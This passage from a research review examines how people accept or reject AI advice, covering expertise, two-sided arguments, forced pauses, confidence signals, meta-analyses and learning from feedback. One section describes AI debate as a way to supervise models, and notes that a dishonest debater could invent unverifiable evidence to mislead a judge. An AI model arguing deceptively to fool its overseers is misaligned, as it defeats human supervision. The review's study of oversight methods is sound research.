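Experts who resist bad advice may also resist good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people who had never tutored. The novices followed more wrong suggestions but were more accurate overall, because the AI was right often enough that deferring to it improved accuracy. Adding written reasoning to the AI's suggestions made participants more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong.

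This can happen even if experts are better at telling right advice from wrong. In an invented example, a novice accepts 95% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice, while an expert accepts 85% and 50%. The expert has the higher d′, 1.04 compared with 0.80. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, the novice correctly accepts or rejects its advice in 87.5% of cases and the expert in 81.5%. The expert does better only if the AI is right less than 75% of the time.

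Expertise doesn't always make people too cautious, though. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied competitive quiz players who could choose when to use an AI, and found a calibration gap of 8% for highly skilled players and 22% for less skilled ones. Experts missed a chance to benefit from the AI in 3.9% of cases and followed it into an error in 1.7%.

### Knowing the answer and checking the reasons

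The evidence supports the first prediction for wrong answers. More experienced readers were better at resisting wrong mammogram categories and false aneurysm alarms, and expert birders kept more of their right answers than non-experts did. But they could have done this by knowing the answer, without examining any reasons. There is much less evidence that experts are better at checking explanations, mainly the weak correlation with dermoscopy experience and the small insulin study, in which shuffled reasons did more harm to less experienced clinicians.

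The evidence for the second prediction comes mostly from the experiment with bird photographs. The rise in dermatologists' agreement with wrong diagnoses is consistent with the prediction but could be due to chance. Neither experiment tested whether experts are more susceptible than novices to a professional-sounding argument for the same wrong answer.

Both predictions could be partly right, because they concern different errors. A vascular surgeon would catch the slip about the artery at once. But if the real cause is a burst cyst and the AI's reasons for a clot are all medically sound, she will recognize each one as correct. To doubt the answer, she has to think of something the AI left out.

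## Experiments with two-sided arguments, warnings and other aids to checking

A doctor who doesn't think of a burst cyst might do better if someone mentioned it. Researchers have tried giving people opposing arguments, making them think before they see the advice, adjusting the help to how much they trust the AI, and showing confidence ratings or warnings. Most of these aids reduce overreliance in at least some tests, but there is less evidence that they help people tell good advice from bad.

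### Arguments for and against

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers in five groups of 16 judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to fool readers, using facts from Wikipedia. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true. The groups differed in what they saw besides the claim. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

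| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

Here d′ counts any judgement that matches ChatGPT's verdict as accepting it, even in the groups that never saw the verdict. (It is above zero for people who saw only the claim because the claims ChatGPT got right were also somewhat easier for people.)

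Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided arguments raised accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. People's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, measured by d′, hardly changed, so the arguments mainly made them agree with ChatGPT less. With groups this small, the difference in d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.5, so a real improvement is still possible. At these rates, two-sided arguments raise overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. At ChatGPT's actual accuracy, people who read the two-sided arguments judged about 69% of claims correctly, compared with 74% for those who read the one-sided explanation. The two-sided text in the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues lowered acceptance in much the same way.

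Readers of both arguments mostly chose the side that seemed stronger, which fails when the model argues well for a false claim. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins. The model wrote that he ranks third when arguing for the claim and fifth when arguing against it. A reader who doesn't know the rankings can't tell which is right. Sometimes the model reached the same conclusion in both arguments, and readers then usually adopted it.

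The Wikipedia passages gave people something to check the claim against, and people were about as accurate overall with them as with ChatGPT's explanation (73%). But reading the passages took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also let people question the model. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew the model was right most of the time, and it was right on three of the four. Everyone made an initial guess and then chatted with the model, but half first read its arguments for both answers.

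People who read the arguments got 73% of their final answers right and the others got 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%. The arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. They also made people move less towards the model's answer in general, with no sign that this depended on whether the answer was right. So the results of this experiment also suggest lower acceptance of the model's answers more than a better ability to tell which are right.

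### Why an opponent might expose errors

In these experiments, nobody replied to the false argument. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, but they also reply to each other over several rounds before a judge picks the winner.

Suppose two debaters are arguing about why a captain in a story abandoned his ship, and the judge hasn't read the story. One debater says the captain was afraid and quotes a line in which his hands shake, which is convincing on its own. The other then quotes the next line, in which a doctor tells the captain that he has a fever. The judge would never have found that line, but can easily see that it matters. When the opponent knows as much as the first debater, the judge only has to assess an objection, which is easier than finding the error.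 The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

The first promising experiments used this kind of task. Judges answered questions about short stories they couldn't read, while the debaters could read and quote the stories. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser. The researchers assigned this adviser to argue for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one otherwise.

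| Experiment | Accuracy after a debate | Accuracy after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, 2023 | 84% | 74% |
| AI debaters, 2023 | 78% | 80% |
| AI debaters, 2024 | 88% | 78% |
| AI debaters, no hidden text, 2026 | 57.6% | 48.8% |

The first two rows come from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time. The AI debaters in that study used less than half as many quotations as the human ones and often repeated them, which may be why their debates didn't help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, and chose its most persuasive arguments from 16 attempts. Judges who saw only the question and the two possible answers scored 60%.

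These gains show that judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A debate doesn't give the judge a recommendation, so the judge can't score well just by agreeing. A judge who accepted everything the single adviser said would score 50%.

But that adviser is also easier to beat than a real model, which usually gives its best answer and is right much more than half the time. If a model were right 95% of the time, a person who accepted all its answers would outperform the judges in every experiment in the table. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any such method with simply deferring to the model.

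Khan and colleagues also tested how persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy, using language models as the judges. When they made debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. When they made a single adviser more persuasive, the judges became less accurate. These results are a reason to give an AI adviser an opponent as models become better at arguing, although they come from only one kind of task and didn't involve human judges.

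### When the judge can't settle the dispute

In the debates about stories, the software marked each quotation that matched the text, and Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only those. Without this safeguard, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. Judges still sometimes reached the wrong verdict, most often because the honest debater argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

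The study in the last row of the table tested debate without such evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants judged a claim before and after reading one debate about it, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

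The rise is statistically significant, but it overstates the benefit. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so its score would probably have risen somewhat even if people had just guessed again. In two other groups, people also read a debate and judged the claim again before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% after people read the debate, and the later discussion didn't help. Based on the percentages, the first debate group had about 92 people and the group that questioned the adviser had about 80. The final difference of 9 points between those two groups therefore has a margin of error of about ±15 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that a debate is better than one adviser.

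Results were more encouraging in another experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Human judges scored 70.1% after a debate, and both they and every kind of AI judge tested did better with a debate than with a single adviser.

Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that debate doesn't consistently beat answering directly when the judge has the same information as the debaters, and that it helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at recognizing the right answer. If both debaters miss something, neither can point it out.

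In the case of the swollen calf, an opponent could argue that a burst cyst can look just like a clot. The doctor has private knowledge of the patient's cyst, and the objection would show her that it matters to the decision. A patient reading the same two arguments would have little basis for choosing between the two plausible causes.

### Making people think before they accept

Medicine has long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca and colleagues adapted this idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 crowd workers. Participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested replacements. In a quarter of cases, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something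 else.

Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. The others used one of three designs meant to force them to think: deciding before seeing the advice, waiting 30 seconds for it, or clicking a button to request it. Results didn't differ significantly among these three designs, so the table combines them. The first row is an estimate from the published averages.

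| | Ingredient to remove: immediate advice | Ingredient to remove: forced thinking | Full decision: immediate advice | Full decision: forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose correctly when the AI was right | 72% | 67% | 46% | 41% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | 30% | 26% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 3% | 9% |
| d′ | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

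When people chose which ingredient to remove, overreliance fell by 16 points, while correct choices with good advice fell by only about 5. They seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad for this choice, but not for the full decision, which included the replacement. A likely reason is that people could check the first choice by comparing the AI's list with the photograph, but couldn't work out the best replacement by thinking harder, because it depended on a database of flavour molecules.

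Forced thinking didn't improve overall performance, because the AI was usually right and people lost some of the benefit of its good advice. Much of the harm from wrong advice also remained. When the AI was wrong, people who used forced thinking found the right ingredient to remove 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants found the forced-thinking designs more complex, with an average rating of 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. A clearer pattern was that people who trusted or liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong.

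The designs may also help some people more than others. When the advice was wrong, forced thinking raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among participants who enjoy difficult thinking. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient to remove.

### Adjusting the help to the person's trust

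A forced pause slows people who are already sceptical as well as those who accept everything. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead changed the help according to how much each person currently trusted the AI. Lay people with university degrees answered school science questions, and doctors chose diagnoses based on lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems, first alone and then with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

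Doctors' trust predicted whether they then accepted a diagnosis. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

If someone's trust was below 5, the AI therefore added an explanation supporting its answer. If it was above 8, the AI added a counter-explanation, which gave a reason or two why the answer might be wrong. The main measure was "total inappropriate reliance", the rate of overreliance plus the rate of underreliance. It can also be written as

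total = 100% − (acceptance of right advice − acceptance of wrong advice)

so it falls when people become more selective, and a general drop in acceptance doesn't necessarily reduce it.

The paper tested three settings: lay people with an AI whose stated confidence was accurate, doctors with the same kind of AI, and lay people with an overconfident AI. Depending on the setting, supporting explanations reduced total inappropriate reliance by 9–38% when trust was low, and counter-explanations reduced it by 19–36% when trust was high. The paper's headline figure of "up to 38%" is thus the best result from one setting, apparently lay people with the overconfident AI, where supporting explanations helped most. Among doctors, inappropriate reliance fell by at least 9% with supporting explanations and at least 19% with counter-explanations. The effects were weaker across all disagreements between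 person and AI, in most of which people got no extra help.

The timing of the explanations seems to have mattered. Showing doctors a supporting explanation every time made their decisions less accurate. This fits the earlier experiments with one-sided justifications, because Srinivasan and Thomason had GPT-4o write a convincing case for each option, right or wrong. Readers may examine such a case if they are sceptical but take it as confirmation if they are trusting. A ten-second pause before lay people could accept the advice also reduced overreliance when their trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help when their trust was low.

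The benefits may be smaller in practice. Each condition had only 30 lay people or 20 doctors, and few contributed many moments of very high or low trust. The comparison of those moments is also not fully randomized, because an explanation can change a person's trust, so the people who still have low trust later may differ between the groups. Total inappropriate reliance can also fall when someone who was rejecting nearly everything moves to a more moderate threshold, even if their d′ stays the same. That would still be useful, but it wouldn't mean they had become better at judging explanations.

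The method also worked with a real language model, although this test included only lay people. With Llama 3.1 as the adviser, underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and overreliance at high trust from 56.4% to 42.4%. But an ordinary chatbot has no measure of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of each interaction, and none of their methods could reliably detect when it was very high or very low.

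### Telling people how confident to be

A confidence signal does some of the checking for the reader. If it is independent of the reader's own impression of the advice, someone who combined the two perfectly would achieve

combined d′ = √(reader's d′² + signal's d′²)

A reader with a d′ of 0.5 who also used a signal with a d′ of 1.0 would reach about 1.12. Most of that comes from the signal, so decisions can improve a lot even if readers get no better at judging the AI's reasoning.

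In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi's group tested such a signal with 72 physicians who had received AI training. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians formed a control group that saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

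The physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the signals helped more when the advice was right or wrong. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with wrong advice, scores on those rose by about 15 points. But green lights may have encouraged physicians to use good advice they would otherwise have ignored. The trial also can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so only the traffic light could help physicians identify which recommendations to doubt.

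Planted errors probably make this kind of signal look better than it would be in practice. The researchers put the errors into the recommendations, so the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. ChatGPT's own mistakes may come from something that many models learned from similar texts. The other models might then rate such a mistake as accurate, and a green light would make it harder to catch.

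A model's wording can also help people judge its answers. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people estimated how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. They overestimated the accuracy of its ordinary answers, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure the answer is A". This made people's estimates more realistic and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

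This aid improved discrimination, at least in people's estimates, but the participants weren't using the advice to make decisions of their own. The benefit depends on the wording being informative, since uninformative expressions of certainty or doubt also swayed people in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

### Warnings, highlighting and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three aids in an experiment with 400 people. All participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o with an explanation. One group also saw a fixed disclaimer telling them to verify the information. Another saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had been less likely to produce. A third group saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out.

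The first task was a pair of difficult LSAT questions. These figures cover cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

All three aids reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but highlighting and unstated answers also seem to have reduced acceptance of right advice. Bo and colleagues measured calibrated reliance by dividing the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice, and only the disclaimer improved this ratio significantly. However, the ratio tends to rise whenever people accept less advice, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Estimates of d′ are higher for all three aids than for ordinary advice, but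 even the disclaimer's advantage of 0.44 has a margin of error of more than ±0.5. The results also rest on only two questions, and none of the aids significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers.

It would be surprising if a fixed disclaimer worked best of the three, since it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. It could work by prompting people to check, which is possible with a logic question. Highlighting varies with the answer, but it marks uncertainty about the next word, so it can flag a choice between two synonyms and leave a false conclusion unmarked.

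The second task was to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar from photographs. None of the aids improved calibrated reliance on this task. Leaving out the AI's final number had the largest effect. If any movement towards the AI's estimate counts as acceptance, people accepted helpful advice 67% of the time instead of 91%, and unhelpful advice 57% of the time instead of 85%. Their d′ was about 0.3 with or without the final number. When it was left out, they had to finish the calculation themselves to get the AI's estimate, and many apparently didn't bother.

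People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had correctly done either. The disclaimer group did better in one respect, gaining less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice. But they saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears with every answer.

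## What pooled analyses of many experiments find

Many of the experiments described so far had too few participants to detect a modest effect. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Experiments measure performance on different scales, so researchers first convert each result into a standardized effect size, which expresses a difference relative to how much individual people vary. Most analyses in this field use Hedges' g:

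g ≈ (average with AI − average in the comparison) ÷ standard deviation between people

If people score 75% with an AI and 70% without it, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g is 0.5 before the correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The headline depends on what the comparison is. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people used an AI that was 73% accurate on two different tasks:

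| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In both tasks, people did better with the AI's help than alone. In the bird task, they also did better than the AI alone, but people judging hotel reviews would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. These comparisons don't show what explanations contribute, because that requires comparing the same advice with and without an explanation.

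### Better than people, but worse than the better party

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The first figure may be too high, because gains tended to be larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished.

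The average also conceals a lot of variation. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair beat both parties in 140 of 315 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore looked for moderators, which are features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects:

| Type of experiment | Pair compared with the better party, g (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
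| Person stronger alone | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| Making a decision | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creating something, such as a text | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| With an explanation | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Without an explanation | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. However, some of this pattern could appear even if they were no better at judging. Suppose that when people disagree with the AI on yes-or-no questions, they accept 50% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. With the accuracies from Cabrera's two tasks, and assuming that people's errors and the AI's are unrelated, the formula given earlier puts their final accuracy at about 69% for hotel reviews and 85% for birds. The same cautious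 behaviour therefore leaves them 4 points below the AI alone on hotel reviews, but 4 points above their own unaided score on birds. Cabrera's participants reached 90% on birds, so they may also have been better at judging when to trust the AI.

Explanations made almost no difference in this analysis, but each of the two estimates has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so a real benefit of 0.1 could easily go unnoticed. Experiments with explanations may also have used different tasks or participants from those without. The evidence is therefore too weak to support the suggestion by Vaccaro and colleagues that researchers should put less emphasis on explanations.

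The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The results were similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (effect size −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second estimate uses only 171 effect sizes because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone.

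This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But when the AI is better at the task than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more will produce such gains, so this doesn't show that explanations helped people judge the advice. The result is also exploratory, and the analysis behind it tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

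### What explanations add to the advice

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was the first meta-analysis to separate the effect of explanations from that of advice. It included nine articles. People did much better with explained advice than with no help (g = 0.59, interval 0.39 to 0.79), but not significantly better than with advice alone (g = 0.07, interval −0.15 to 0.30). For this second comparison, the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in another study would probably lie, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. Adding an explanation in a new setting might therefore do substantial harm or substantial good.

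Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled three times as many articles. People given explained advice again did much better than people given no support (g = 0.52, interval 0.28 to 0.76). The comparison with advice alone included more than 7,700 participants, enough to detect a small benefit from the explanation itself (g = 0.09, interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person given explained advice does better than about 54% of people given only the advice and about 70% of people given no support.

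Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomization, participants excluded after assignment to a group, and selective reporting:

| Risk of bias | Studies | Explained advice compared with advice alone, g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
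| High | 4 | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

(The study counts cover the whole meta-analysis, and not every study made this comparison.)

The trend depends mostly on the few high-risk studies, since the other two estimates are close together and both intervals include zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit falls to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15). The trend doesn't extend to the comparison with no support, where low-risk studies found a larger gain (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37), although that difference could be due to chance. So the evidence for adding explanations depends partly on weak studies, while the evidence for AI advice doesn't seem to.

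Haag also compared three kinds of explanation. The estimated benefit was 0.11 for showing which features influenced the AI, 0.07 for showing similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what change to a case would have changed the AI's answer. These differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that how well the explanation fits the task matters more. That would agree with the maze experiments, where highlighting a route helped but describing the same route in words didn't.

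The two meta-analyses define an explanation slightly differently. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence figure as an explanation, while Haag counts advice with a confidence figure as unexplained. This matters because an explanation adds less when people already see a confidence figure, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

### The reply about feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (first posted December 2025, revised version published September 2026) that Vaccaro's first meta-analysis is too pessimistic about people and AI working together. They re-analysed all 74 of its papers. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never learned which of their answers were right. Under those conditions, people can hardly learn which explanations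 tend to come with wrong advice.

Only ten of the papers included outcome feedback, which means telling participants the correct answers as they go along. Berger and colleagues compared these with the rest. The estimates again show how the pair did against the better party, with 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right:

| | With feedback | Without feedback | Estimated difference |
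|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Studies with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

(The model estimates each difference directly, so the columns don't subtract exactly.)

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve results mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. When the AI gave explanations, the data favoured a model in which feedback affects results over one in which it doesn't by a factor of about 21. Without explanations, the data slightly favoured the model with no effect of feedback.

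The loss without feedback is clear, but the interval for the gain with feedback includes zero. The loss also doesn't show that explanations did harm, because it is measured against the better of the person or the AI working alone, not against pairs that got the advice without an explanation. The pairs might have done as badly, or worse, with the advice alone.

### Why the feedback result is only a correlation

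None of the 74 papers reports an experiment that randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The re-analysis therefore compares different experiments, which also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Any of these differences could have produced the better results.

According to the supplement to the re-analysis, only four of the ten papers with feedback used explanations, and they supply just 24 effect sizes. In one of the four, by Bansal and colleagues, the pairs beat both the person and the AI working alone, with or without explanations. Bansal and colleagues had chosen an AI about as accurate as the participants, which makes it easier for a pair to beat both. Another of the four, by Alufaisan and colleagues, produced the largest loss from adding explanations in Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis. So in at least two of the four papers, comparing results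 with and without explanations gives no sign that explanations were responsible for good results, even though participants received feedback.

Berger and colleagues tried to rule out other causes by adding each of the moderators from Vaccaro's meta-analysis to their model in turn. Feedback still went with better results in every version. This is somewhat reassuring, but adding one feature at a time can't separate several that occur together in a handful of papers. The moderators also record which party was stronger but not by how much, so they can't fully account for a choice like the one Bansal and colleagues made. (There is a problem with the counts as well. The re-analysis reports 172 effect sizes with explanations, but the meta-analysis whose coding it uses reports 142.)

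In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that people learned over time to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This makes it more plausible that feedback itself helps, and suggests that averages over a whole session understate what people can learn. But people can learn that an AI is generally better than they are without learning to recognize a bad explanation. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that showing a causal effect would require experiments that vary the feedback.

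### What the averages can't show

These meta-analyses all pool performance, usually accuracy, rather than the separate rates at which people accept right and wrong advice. An average effect near zero can therefore hide a large change in behaviour. For example, the invented explanation used earlier to illustrate discrimination improved performance when the AI was mostly right and reduced it when the AI was right half the time. A meta-analysis of those two cases would find almost no effect, even though people became much more willing to accept wrong advice in both.

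The pooled figures also partly reflect how often experimenters chose to make the AI wrong. For 65 of the 370 effect sizes in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis, researchers made up the AI's advice instead of using a working AI. All 370 came from laboratory or online settings. To judge whether explanations would help its doctors, a hospital would need to know how often its own system is wrong, and on which cases.

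Averages also combine explanations that could have helped with others that had little chance of helping. Guo and colleagues re-analysed two earlier studies to see how much useful information the explanations could have given people. In the study of deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and the explanations contained little that people weren't already using, so it is unsurprising that they didn't help much. Averaging two such studies would suggest a modest benefit, which neither study found.

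The biggest gap in this evidence is the effect of showing people a model's reasoning trace. The direct estimates of what explanations add come mostly from experiments that used classifiers, which sort cases into categories, and explained their outputs with highlighted features, similar cases or counterfactuals. Vaccaro's first meta-analysis stops in mid-2023, before reasoning models appeared. *AutoAnalysis* covers language models, but it compares people who have an AI with people who don't, or with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. It doesn't estimate what happens when two groups see the same answer from a language model and only one sees the reasoning.

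## How reliance changes with experience and feedback

In the pooled experiments, feedback was associated with better results, but it is unclear what people learned from it. To choose well between their own judgement and the AI's, people need to know how accurate the AI is overall, what kinds of cases it fails on, and how well they would do on those cases themselves.

In an invented example, a doctor and an AI each judge whether 100 patients with a swollen leg have a clot:

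| Patients | Number | AI right | Doctor right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complications | 60 | 57 | 55 |
| Recent surgery | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Earlier knee trouble | 20 | 11 | 17 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80 |

If the doctor knows only that the AI is right 80% of the time, she has no basis for choosing which advice to reject. She will be right 80 times in 100 whether she accepts all of its answers or none. Suppose she then learns that it does badly with patients who have had surgery and patients with knee trouble. If she relies on her own judgement for both groups, she will be right only 82 times, because she is even worse than the AI at judging the surgery patients. If she knows this too, she will overrule the AI only for the knee patients and be right 86 times.

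### Reacting to the AI's overall record

People can misjudge even how well an algorithm performs on average. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", a tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Their participants could bet on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person. Those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

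But people don't always react this way. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Kahr and colleagues asked people to estimate the prison sentences in 20 criminal cases with advice from either an accurate or an inaccurate AI. People trusted the accurate AI more, and their stated trust in it grew as they worked through the cases. So people can learn roughly how good an AI is from a short series of decisions.

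### Learning where an AI fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can learn when an AI is likely to be wrong. Online workers had to decide whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. They could accept the advice of an AI called Marvin or press a button that gave the right answer. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting paid on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Workers saw the result after every round. The researchers had defined "defective" at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

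In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and only after about 45 rounds seemed to realize that colour didn't matter. On average, workers came closer to the best possible score the longer they played. They did worse when Marvin's errors took two rules to describe, and generally when the objects had more visible features.

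Workers still learned, though less easily, when Marvin made errors on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern. When it also made errors on 15% of the other objects, the share of workers who chose the better action stayed close to half. The payoffs may partly explain this. Accepting Marvin's advice on those other objects now earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was always right about them, so workers had little to gain from learning to trust it. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which probably makes people seem better at learning than they are.

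An update can make such knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) examines updates that make an AI more accurate on average but introduce errors where users had learned to trust it. According to Bansal and colleagues, these updates can make the team perform worse.

Developers could instead tell users where an AI fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found in three experiments that such descriptions can improve results. The benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could correct them. In the invented example, a warning about surgical patients would not help the doctor unless she had a better way to diagnose them.

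### Choosing AI partners in a quiz competition

The competition in *AI, Take the Wheel* was closer to ordinary use, because the players worked with language models that made their own mistakes. Across two tournaments, 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams worked with 16 AI systems. Entrants to an open contest had built the systems from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each team picked two AI partners at a time. At first the players knew the systems only by nicknames such as "Magicarp".

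On some questions, an AI could buzz in and answer without asking its human teammates. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut all of its members out of the question, so teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One question, whose answer was Christ, began with a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

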